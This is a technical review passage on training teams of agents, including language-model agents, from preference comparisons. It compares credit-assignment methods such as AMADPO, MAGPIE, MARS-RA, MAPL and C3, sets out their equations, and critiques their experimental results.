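*DPM* (Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) adds comparisons between agents to the usual comparisons between trajectories. Kou and colleagues say that DPM uses the language model GPT-4o to rank the agents' actions at every time step of a recording. Their own method, AMADPO, compares each agent only with itself, to determine in which of the two recordings it did better.

For a pair of recordings with N agents and T steps each, DPM needs 2T × N(N − 1)/2 agent comparisons and AMADPO needs N. With five agents and 50 steps, DPM needs 1,000 comparisons and AMADPO needs 5.

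| Team and length of recording | DPM | AMADPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 50 steps | 300 | 3 |
| 5 agents, 50 steps | 1,000 | 5 |
| 5 agents, 100 steps | 2,000 | 5 |
| 10 agents, 50 steps | 4,500 | 10 |

These counts exaggerate the difference in effort. One ranking of five agents contains ten comparisons, so GPT-4o can supply the 1,000 comparisons as 100 rankings. AMADPO's judge must also follow an agent through two whole recordings to answer one question. Even so, few people would rank five agents a hundred times to label one pair.

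DPM's rankings cannot show whether the whole team did well at a given time step, because adding the same amount to every agent's score at that step doesn't change the agents' order. That information has to come from the trajectory comparisons. AMADPO's comparisons don't change when a constant is added to all of one agent's scores, so they cannot show whether one agent contributes more than another.

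Mu and colleagues object to comparing different agents because doing so presumes that their roles are comparable. They argue that such comparisons are meaningless or misleading when agents observe different things, have different actions available and pursue different goals. The objection matters little for a squad of identical marines, but to compare a marine with the unit that heals it, a judge would need some way to weigh damage done against damage repaired. Kang and colleagues nevertheless report significant improvements on the StarCraft tasks, though their method also turns a sparse reward into a dense one, which could account for part of the gain.

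### How AMADPO uses the agent-level labels

AMADPO trains the policies directly on preferences, without a separate reward. It works as follows:

1. Train a network, usually MAPT, on a small set of labelled pairs. The loss is the pairwise loss for the team's label plus λ times the sum of the pairwise losses for the agents' own labels.
2. Use the network to label further pairs of recordings with a team preference.
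3. Convert the agents' scores ρᵢ in each recording into weights that add up to 1.
4. Train the policies to stay close to the preferred recording and away from the rejected one, using the weights.

In the preferred recording, agent i's weight is

ωᵢ = exp(ρᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(ρⱼ/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. In the rejected recording, the scores have the opposite sign, so the worst agents get the largest weights. If dᵢ is the distance between agent i's policy and its recorded actions, the distance for the team is d = Σ ωᵢdᵢ. The training loss is

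−log [exp(−d⁺) / (exp(−d⁺) + λₚ exp(−d⁻))],

where d⁺ is the distance to the preferred recording, d⁻ the distance to the rejected one, and λₚ a constant between 0 and 1.

With the scores from the three-agent example and τ = 1, agent 3 has a weight of 6% in the preferred recording, so the team hardly copies its poor play. In the rejected recording, agent 3 plays well. If the signs were not reversed, its weight there would be 79%, and training would mostly drive it away from that good play. Reversing the signs reduces the weight to 6%.

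All the weights in the printed loss are positive, so training still moves agent 3 away from its good play in the rejected recording, though less strongly. To copy that play, agent 3 needs another pair in which the same behaviour appears in the preferred recording. The loss therefore does less than Kou and colleagues suggest when they describe this as learning from good agents in both recordings.

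Another problem is that the weights compare the agents within a recording, while the labels compare each agent only with itself. If a network averages over time steps, giving every healer a constant bonus changes the weights without changing either part of the training loss. When Kou and colleagues checked the weights on two of the hardest StarCraft tasks, MAPT mostly gave larger weights to the more skilled agents. Two simpler networks trained on the same agent-level labels gave many poor agents above-average weights, so the labels alone were not enough to identify the good agents.

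The main experiments used two datasets for each of twelve StarCraft tasks, and each dataset had 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. AMADPO had the highest average return of any method without access to the true reward on 17 of the 24 datasets. It also beat ICQ trained with the true reward on 19 of the 24. On the "medium" dataset for the corridor task, AMADPO reached 13.7, versus 10.4 with the true reward and 0.63 with MAPT's learned reward.

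The closest comparison for AMADPO is a multi-agent version of contrastive preference learning (CPL), which also trains policies directly but gives every agent equal weight. AMADPO did better on 21 of the 24 datasets. Part of this advantage may come from AMADPO's trained network, which can label extra pairs.

The test of the reversed weights is harder to interpret. Reversing the weights raised the return on all four datasets, for instance from 4.78 to 6.85 on the "low" data for MMM2. But the four averages for the unreversed version also appear as the results of a variant with a different distance measure, with two of them swapped. At least one of the two tests is probably misreported.

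Scripts supplied all the labels. The team's label came from the true reward, and each agent's label came from the skill level of the policy that controlled it. In one example with five agents, three play at a medium level and two at a poor level in the preferred recording, and each agent's level is swapped in the rejected one. The script compares the two versions of an agent by these levels alone, without using the agent's behaviour. A human judge would have to compare them from the recordings, where a skilled agent may have a bad run.

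### One judge for each agent

MAGPIE, a method by Mu and colleagues, gives each agent its own judge, who compares recordings by how well that agent filled its role, worked with the others and contributed to the team's goal. Each judge therefore assesses only one agent, and nobody has to compare a speaker with a listener.

Each judge's labels train a separate reward model r̂ᵢ(s, a) with the Bradley–Terry loss. Each model takes the global state and the joint action as input, because an agent's contribution can depend on what the others do. The team reward is the sum of these models' outputs, and QMIX trains the team on it. The judges label 300 new pairs per agent after every 500 iterations of training.

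In the three-agent example, agent 3's judge prefers the second recording, but when MAGPIE adds up the rewards, the total is 7 for the first and 5 for the second. The totals differ by 2, so MAGPIE adds a penalty of 0.02 times 2, or 0.04, to agent 3's loss. The penalty is meant to reduce the inconsistency, whereas AMADPO treats such a conflict as useful information about agent 3. Removing the penalty had little effect apart from slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues explain that serious conflicts are rare in their tasks because the judges already take the team's goal into account.

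As in iterative MA-TREX, the models with the largest score differences dominate the sum. The paper's analysis assumes all the models share one scale, but independent judges do not guarantee this.

Another assumption is that if one agent changes its policy while the others keep theirs, its judge prefers the new behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's expected return. To do this by watching the agent, a judge must already have solved the credit assignment problem. A judge could instead compare the two team returns, since only one agent has changed, but a joint ranking would give the same answer. Separate judges add information when several agents change at once, but the assumption doesn't require them to be right in that case.

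From this and further assumptions, Mu and colleagues prove that a simple procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium. It tries alternative policies for one agent at a time, keeps any change that the agent's judge prefers, and stops when no judge prefers another change. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 6, a team that starts at (B, B) stays there because it is already at an equilibrium. A team that starts at (A, B) ends with 6 if the first agent moves first and with 10 if the second does.

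Mu and colleagues write that good agent-level preferences will drive the team towards globally optimal policies, but they prove only that it reaches an equilibrium. They describe this first theorem as an existence proof with impractical assumptions. To support the actual algorithm, they use a second theorem, which shows that any joint policy that maximises the summed rewards is an equilibrium of the true game. That equilibrium can also be the worse one. Suppose (A, A) is the better equilibrium, but each agent's learned reward is 2 at (A, A), 3 at (B, B) and 0 at the mismatches. Both judges have then ranked every deviation by a single agent correctly, but the summed reward is 4 at (A, A) and 6 at (B, B), so the team chooses (B, B). Judges who also compared the two equilibria could prevent this, but Mu and colleagues link the judges' preferences to the team's return only for changes by one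 agent.

Errors in the reward models weaken the guarantee further. If every model is accurate to within ε, no agent can gain more than 2nε/(1 − γ) by deviating alone, where n is the number of agents and γ is the discount factor. For three agents and the paper's discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 600ε, so an error of 0.01 allows a gain of up to 6.

The experiments used scripted judges with a separate rule for each role. In cooperative communication, the speaker's rule favours naming the right landmark, and the listener's rule favours moving to the landmark named. Lowe and colleagues had found that a shared reward penalises the speaker for the listener's mistakes, and the separate rules avoid this problem. On the phone production line, the rule for the first station counts the output of the whole line and penalises overflow at the next station. The designers of the rules had thus worked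 out much of the credit assignment in advance.

With these labels, MAGPIE performed about as well as QMIX with the true reward on all four tasks, though it learned slightly more slowly on the landmark task. A map of the learned rewards on that task shows each agent's reward peaking near landmarks that no teammate occupies. This is more direct evidence than the team's return that the credit was divided sensibly.

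The experiments provide less evidence that MAGPIE avoids reward design. Each rule scores both recordings and selects the one with the higher score, so someone had to write a score for every role. Human judges would remove that work, but if an iteration is one 25-step episode, a million steps of training would require 24,000 comparisons per agent, or 100 hours per judge at 15 seconds each. Mu and colleagues accept automated judges and regard cheap rules as a way to avoid the cost of human judges.

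### Language models as judges

A language model can supply thousands of labels without a hand-written score for each agent. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) use one for cases where one agent's useful action cancels another's harmful one. They ask the model to rank two states from each agent's point of view, rather than asking which is better for the team. If one agent reaches an empty landmark just as another leaves its own, the later state should rank higher for the first agent and lower for the second.

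Each agent has its own scoring function, trained on these rankings. The function serves as a potential, so the agent earns reward when its score rises and loses reward when it falls. This limits the harm from inconsistent answers. If the language model ranks each of two states higher half the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores, and moving between them earns almost no reward. Repeated queries cannot correct a mistake that the language model makes every time. Lin and colleagues report that their teams learned faster and reached higher returns than teams trained with standard multi-agent methods.

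Some feedback about individual agents requires little analysis of credit. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* trains a group of unmanned boats with intra-agent, inter-agent and intra-team feedback, and tests them on region constraints, collision avoidance and task allocation. A judge can see that a boat has left its permitted region without considering the other boats. But a collision involves at least two boats, and a poor allocation of tasks may not be any single boat's fault. The approach is meant for human feedback, but these tests also used a language model instead of human judges.

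### Ranking robots from their camera images

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparisons between different agents. At each decision, a multimodal model, which can process images as well as text, receives the camera images of two robots and a description of the task. It rates one robot as contributing more to the team, or rates the two as equal. The model compares each pair twice, with the images in opposite orders, because the order can bias such models.

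The Bradley–Terry model, applied here to agents instead of trajectories, turns the comparison results into one score per agent. A softmax then converts the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. With two agents, an agent's share is the fraction of comparisons it won, counting a tie as half a win. With more agents, the fit also has to reconcile contradictory results.

The shares act as potentials in the training reward. If ψᵢ(t) is agent i's share at step t, the agent receives the team's ordinary reward plus

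ρ[γψᵢ(t + 1) − ψᵢ(t)],

where ρ sets the size of the bonus. With ρ = 1 and γ = 0.99, an agent whose share rises from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a bonus of 0.294. If its share then stays at 0.6, it loses 0.006 per step. Wang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that bonuses of this form leave the Nash equilibria of a task unchanged. A poor judge can therefore slow the team down or steer it towards a worse equilibrium, but should not create new ones.

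This reward makes the agents compete for shares. Before the final step, their bonuses add up to ρ(γ − 1), or −0.01 in the example, whether the team is doing well or badly, so all the information about the team's progress has to come from the sparse team reward. Shares also shift when the team changes size, and the method is designed to allow such changes. If one of four equally good robots runs out of battery, the share of each of the others rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and each gets a bonus of 0.08 without having improved.

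Wang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The table gives the success rates of the final policies in percent:

| Task | Robots | MAPPO alone | With MARS-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through a gate without colliding | 2 | 2 | 52 |
| Herd sheep into another room | 3 | 6 | 68 |
| Collect all the balls | 4 | 3 | 46 |

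These are large gains over the same algorithm without the judge. MARS-RA also beat a version in which the multimodal model scored every agent directly from 0 to 1. This suggests that comparing agents is easier for the model than scoring them, but MARS-RA also used more queries, which may explain part of the difference. With four robots it makes 12 comparisons per decision, and Wang and colleagues found that extra queries helped, especially with weaker judges. On the cooking game Overcooked, direct scoring worked about as well.

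The method requires more comparisons than human judges could make. The robots make a decision every 32 steps and train for 50 million steps. If all four stay active throughout, that comes to almost 19 million comparisons.

Wang and colleagues checked the judges' verdicts against a detailed reward for each agent, which the simulator can compute but which is not given to the team. GPT-5.1 was right 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 70%. Three small versions of the open model Qwen3-VL scored between 43% and 52%, compared with about 33% for guessing evenly among a win, a loss and a tie. Most mistakes occurred when both robots faced a wall and neither image showed anything useful, so even a judge that reasoned better would have lacked the information to assign credit.

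The verdicts were fairly consistent. Among sets of three agents, 9% formed a cycle in which each agent beat one of the others, compared with 25% for random answers. Wang and colleagues also prove that the estimated scores approach the judge's underlying scores as comparisons accumulate. More queries therefore average out random errors but not a bias shared across the answers, such as a habit of crediting the robot nearest the goal. If the judge's underlying scores equalled the agents' Shapley values, the estimates would approach those too, but Wang and colleagues offer this as a way to interpret the scores and don't suggest that it happens in practice.

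The robots in the three main tasks have the same abilities, so those tasks hardly test Mu and colleagues' objection to comparing unlike roles. One Overcooked kitchen does test it, because the cook on the left can reach the ingredients and plates but no stove, while the cook on the right has the stove but no ingredients. Neither can serve a soup alone, so it is unclear what it would mean for one to contribute more. MARS-RA still did better there than SAMA, a method that uses a language model to set subgoals. So comparing unlike agents can help training even when the comparison has no clear meaning as a measure of credit, perhaps because the bonuses still encourage both cooks to appear active in useful places.

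In a final test, two real robots passed through a doorway without colliding in 16 of 25 attempts, after training in a simulated copy of the room. The judge was the largest of the small Qwen models, with 16 comparisons per decision, and was needed only during training.

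## Teams of language models trained on comparisons of joint results

In MARS-RA, a language model judges robots, but language models can also be the agents. Two of them might write a program or plan a trip together, and a judge then compares two finished programs or itineraries. These comparisons form a joint ranking, as in MA-TREX. But each action is now a whole text, so an agent can't try every alternative, and a list of positions can't serve as the global state.

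In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) train teams of language models from comparisons of the teams' joint results. Their framework, MAPL, covers two kinds of team and two ways of learning.

### Histories in place of states

At each turn, every agent receives a prompt (its observation) and writes a response (its action). Part of the state, such as what the user has in mind, stays hidden. The reward model therefore estimates the reward for the team's next responses from the joint history, which is all the agents' prompts and responses so far.

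In the decentralised formulation, each agent sees only its own history and can't read what the others are writing. This is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process from the background section, with a judge in place of the reward. In the centralised formulation, the policy reads the joint history, either because the agents share everything or because a coordinator writes all the responses. Liu and colleagues use a single larger model as the coordinator in their experiments, so there is no credit to divide among separately trained agents.

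The judge sees two complete runs at the same task and picks the one with the higher return.

### With and without a reward model

The two-stage method, multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback (MARLHF), first fits a reward model r̃ to the comparisons. For a preferred run (+) and a rejected run (−), the loss is

−log σ(Σ r̃(h⁺ₜ, a⁺ₜ) − Σ r̃(h⁻ₜ, a⁻ₜ)),

where h is the joint history, a the joint action, t the turn, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is T-REX's pairwise loss with histories in place of states.

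The team then attempts each task several times, four in the experiments. The advantage of an attempt is its predicted return minus the group's average. If the four predicted returns are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the advantages are 1, 0, 0 and −1. A correction then multiplies them by 4/3, which is equivalent to leaving each attempt out of its own average. Both agents receive the same advantage, so training makes everything they wrote in the first attempt more likely, even if only one of them was responsible for its higher return. A penalty keeps the agents close to the models they started from.

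The direct method, MADPO, skips the reward model. It extends direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a single language model on comparisons, and its loss is

−log σ(ηΔ), with Δ = log [π(τ⁺)/π₀(τ⁺)] − log [π(τ⁻)/π₀(τ⁻)].

Here π(τ) is the probability that the team writes all the responses in run τ, π₀ is the same probability for a fixed reference team, and η is a constant. Decentralised agents write independently, so Δ is a sum of one term per agent. Liu and colleagues call an agent's term its margin of contribution. But the term measures how far training has moved that agent towards the preferred run, not how much the agent helped the team.

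The size of each agent's update also depends on the shared total, through the factor 1 − σ(ηΔ). This factor is 0.5 at the start. With η = 0.1 and terms of 30 and 0 for the two agents, it falls to about 0.05. The second agent then learns almost nothing more from that pair, even if its text was the reason for the judge's choice.

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already applied this kind of loss to systems of several models. In one test, a language model writes three captions and an image generator turns them into a sequence of pictures in which some quality, such as anger, should steadily increase. Training both models on 6,000 scripted comparisons raised the share of sequences in the right order from 32% to 73%. Training only the language model gave 65%, and training only the image generator gave 38%. Retraining the language model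 helped more, but these figures don't divide the credit for any particular sequence. In a second test, with two language models, evaluators preferred the jointly trained system to an untrained one 66.4% of the time. The figure was 57.3% when each model had been trained separately on preferences.

### Choosing an opponent for the comparison

Liu and colleagues collect new comparisons in rounds. After the first round, each pair has one run from the team in training and one from a comparator, which may be a copy of the team or another model. Each round produces 20 pairs, and they keep the four whose winning runs have the highest true return. A joint ranking would not supply that return. When it is unavailable, they suggest selecting with a learned reward or some other substitute.

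The team and the comparator can both be decentralised or both be centralised. In the third pairing, decentralised agents learn from comparisons with a centralised team, which one might expect to coordinate better.

The experiments cover four tasks, each with two agents:

- In writing, one agent writes a short summary of a Reddit post and the other a detailed one.
- In coding, one agent writes a helper function and the other a main function that should use it.
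- In tool use, the agents divide a request into function calls that run in parallel.
- In travel planning, one agent chooses the route, transport and hotels, and the other chooses the restaurants and sights.

The agents are small Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives a quality score for writing, the test pass rate for coding, the share of correct results for tool use, and the share of itineraries that make practical sense for travel, all in percent and averaged over five runs:

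| Training | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, agents work in parallel | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| True reward, shared advantage (MAGRPO) | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
| True reward, central critic | 95.2 | 75.2 | 53.4 | 84.3 |
| MARLHF, both decentralised | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| MARLHF, both centralised | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| MARLHF, centralised comparator only | 56.4 | 20.3 | 14.9 | 62.4 |
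| MADPO, both decentralised | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| MADPO, both centralised | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| MADPO, centralised comparator only | 74.9 | 16.5 | 11.1 | 40.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MAPL comes close to MAGRPO, their earlier method for training on a true reward. The best MAPL variant does so on writing (92.9 against MAGRPO's 93.5) and travel (76.4 against 76.2), but the travel score comes from one larger model that writes the whole itinerary. Decentralised agents trained on comparisons scored 70.5 on travel and about half of MAGRPO's score on tool use. A single untrained model of comparable total size got 47.5% of the tool-use requests right, though it made more than twice as many calls as each decentralised agent.

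MARLHF did better than MADPO in five of the eight comparisons where the team and comparator were of the same kind. The widest gap was on travel, where decentralised MADPO's score collapsed partway through training and ended well below the untrained team's. Small differences in the table mean little, because the test sets contain only 16 coding problems, 40 tool-use requests and 22 trips. One coding problem can move a run's score by six points.

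Scripts produced the labels from hand-written rewards, the kind that preference learning is meant to replace. The reward for writing depends on the two summaries' relative length, shared vocabulary and use of transition words, so a team could score well with a poor summary.

### Why the centralised comparator did harm

Suppose a trip covers two cities. A centralised comparator can fix the route and then pick restaurants in the right city for each day. Its itinerary wins the comparison, and training pushes the second agent towards those restaurants. But that agent can't see which city its partner has chosen for each day, so it may schedule them on days when the trip is in the other city. The agents could avoid this with a convention, such as visiting the cities in the order the user named them, but the comparator doesn't need one.

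Liu and colleagues describe this as a gap in information and in what the agents can realise. The centralised comparator also has about as many parameters as both agents together, so its greater ability could cause part of the harm. In another test, MARLHF scored 48.8 on coding with a decentralised comparator whose models were twice the size of the agents, compared with 20.3 with the centralised comparator and 61.0 with a decentralised one whose models were the same size as the agents. Most of the loss on coding therefore seems to come from the difference in information. On travel, however, MARLHF scored lower with the larger decentralised comparator (56.4) than with the centralised one (62.4).

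### When the two-stage method becomes unstable

Liu and colleagues report that MARLHF's results can vary widely when comparisons are scarce, when the comparator differs greatly from the agents, or when a critic trains the policies. The average scores also fell in most of these cases:

| Decentralised MARLHF | Writing | Coding | Tool use | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
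| All pairs collected before training | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| Comparator models twice as large | 66.9 | 48.8 | 18.8 | 56.4 |
| Central critic | 23.9 | 46.5 | 7.2 | 37.5 |
| Separate critics | 26.7 | 38.9 | 4.6 | 14.6 |

With the true reward, the central critic gave the best team results on every one of the four tasks except writing. With a learned reward, the writing team performed about as well after training as before. Liu and colleagues explain that the critic has to fit a reward that is inaccurate and changes between rounds, so its own errors add to those in the reward. MA-TREX also relies on critics, but it learned its first reward from 1,500 labelled pairs, while Liu and colleagues' reward model learns from at most 16 selected pairs.

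When Liu and colleagues collected all the coding pairs in advance, one agent ended up doing everything while the other stayed idle, however many pairs they added. The untrained models hardly ever cooperated, so the data contained almost no cooperation for the judge to prefer. Besides this coverage problem, the shared signal does nothing to discourage idleness, because the idle agent gets full credit whenever its partner succeeds.

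Adding a third agent raised the untrained team's tool-use score from 12.8 to 17.5 but lowered the score after MARLHF from 22.7 to 18.4. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer histories and harder credit assignment. On the travel task, where they split the second agent's job in two, the score after training rose slightly, from 70.5 to 72.6.

Learning from comparisons also took more computation. On tool use, decentralised MARLHF used three high-end graphics processors for ten hours, while MAGRPO used two for four hours.

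### Replacing one message and running the rest again

In all of these experiments, every agent in a decentralised team learns from one team-level signal. Several recent methods derive a separate signal for each agent from the same final result. This is easier with text than in robotics, because researchers can use a transcript to restore a team exactly to an earlier moment, provided the transcript records everything the agents read.

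*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3. The method stops a run just before one agent writes a message, samples several alternative messages, and lets the rest of the team finish the run from each one. A message's advantage is its average final reward minus the average for the alternatives.

In the main C3 experiment, one agent writes a plan for a maths problem and the other solves the problem using that plan. C3 samples two plans and four solutions for each. If three solutions from the first plan are right and one from the second is, the plans get advantages of 0.5 and −0.5. C3 also compares each solution with the other three from the same plan. Under the first plan, a right solution gets 1 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33 and the wrong one gets −1. The second agent's signal therefore doesn't depend on whether it received a good plan.

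With eight runs per problem for every method, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for a method with a central critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. Unlike most of the studies described so far, Chen and colleagues also tested the credit estimates themselves. They ranked alternative messages using 16 fresh continuations of each, then compared other estimates with that ranking. The rank correlation was 0.69 for C3's estimates from four continuations and 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Two independent sets of 16 continuations had a rank correlation of 0.73 with each other.

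The signal is weaker in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether each half gave a similar ranking of the first agent's messages. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chains, the first message made little difference to the final answer.

C3 needs a numerical reward, which here is whether the answer is right. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes an alternative that removes one agent and compares the team's results with and without it. Chen and colleagues object that deleting a message puts the remaining agents in an unusual situation. The resulting error doesn't change the ranking of one agent's messages, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

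### Turning replays into rankings

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) uses replays to produce ranked pairs for systems that combine components such as language models, search tools and model selectors. For each component, it samples two outputs from the same input, runs the later components several times from each, and ranks the output with the higher average team score first. It then uses the pairwise loss to train a local reward function for that component. As the other components change, Optimas collects new pairs to keep the local rewards up to date.

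These labels come from numerical scores, but a judge could also supply them by comparing the finished results. Joint comparisons can therefore train a separate reward for each agent if the two runs share a history and differ only in one agent's output and the later agents' responses to it. Like AMADPO's labels, such pairs can't show which component contributes most.

Across five systems, including medical question answering and code generation, Optimas improved on the best alternative by 11.9% on average. Its local rewards picked the better of two outputs 78% of the time, compared with 49.5% for GPT-4o given 20 examples, which is no better than guessing. This is a reason to doubt methods that ask a language model to judge an agent's contribution without running the rest of the system.

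Wu and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, Optimas converges to a point where no change to a single component can improve the system. As with MAGPIE, that point may be the worse of two equilibria.

### Estimating contributions without replays

Replays are slow when each final result takes long to evaluate. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids them by fitting an additive model to the numerical rewards of complete runs. The model has one term for each agent's action. When actions are free text, COSAC first groups similar responses. The rewards determine each agent's terms only up to a constant, which doesn't matter because COSAC compares each action only with the same agent's other options. It also samples how later agents would respond to each option and uses the fitted model to predict the effect on the reward, so an early agent gets credit for its influence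 on later ones.

In a test where only the combination of actions matters, two agents earn 1 if their choices are both odd or both even and −1 otherwise. The additive model explained 18% of the variation in reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions raised this to 64%, but the number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

In artificial tasks with known rewards, the shared signal was slightly better for two agents and COSAC was better for four or more. With ten agents, the average shortfall from the best reward was 0.102 for COSAC and 0.125 for the shared signal. The results for language models are less clear. On ten programming tasks, COSAC reduced the average shortfall during training by 61%, but a single task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. COSAC did better than the shared signal on four tasks, worse on four and the same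 on two.

### Whether teams need separate credit

Some recent systems deliberately keep the shared signal. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage and notes that simple methods with a shared reward have matched credit-splitting ones on StarCraft tasks. *s$^3$* (2026) gives the same credit to every message and piece of private reasoning, and uses other teams' attempts at the same problem as the baseline. With enough attempts, an agent's useless actions should turn up about as often in good results as in bad ones, so their effects average out. Larger teams need more attempts because each agent's signal contains more noise from its teammates.

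Rewarding agents for their own success can be worse than giving them a shared reward. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), groups of agents search documents for contradictions. By step 40 of training, an agent rewarded for its own findings had more than doubled its score when working alone, but groups of such agents did worse than groups of untrained agents. Under this individual reward, two agents that report the same contradiction each get full credit, so they have no reason to divide up the search. A team reward, however, gives a member who made only false claims as much as the others. The paper's version of the Shapley value splits the reward for a finding among the agents that reported it and penalizes agents for their own false claims. This is possible because the task shows which agent reported what, information that a comparison of two finished results lacks.

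*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) keeps the team's result as the main signal and uses a judge only to correct it. In teams that research a question, the judge rates each assistant's report as helpful, harmful or neutral. An assistant is not penalised for a helpful report when the run fails, and it gets no credit for a harmful report when the run succeeds. For neutral reports, the team's signal is left unchanged. The judge only has to decide whether a report contained useful evidence, not estimate how much it changed the final answer.
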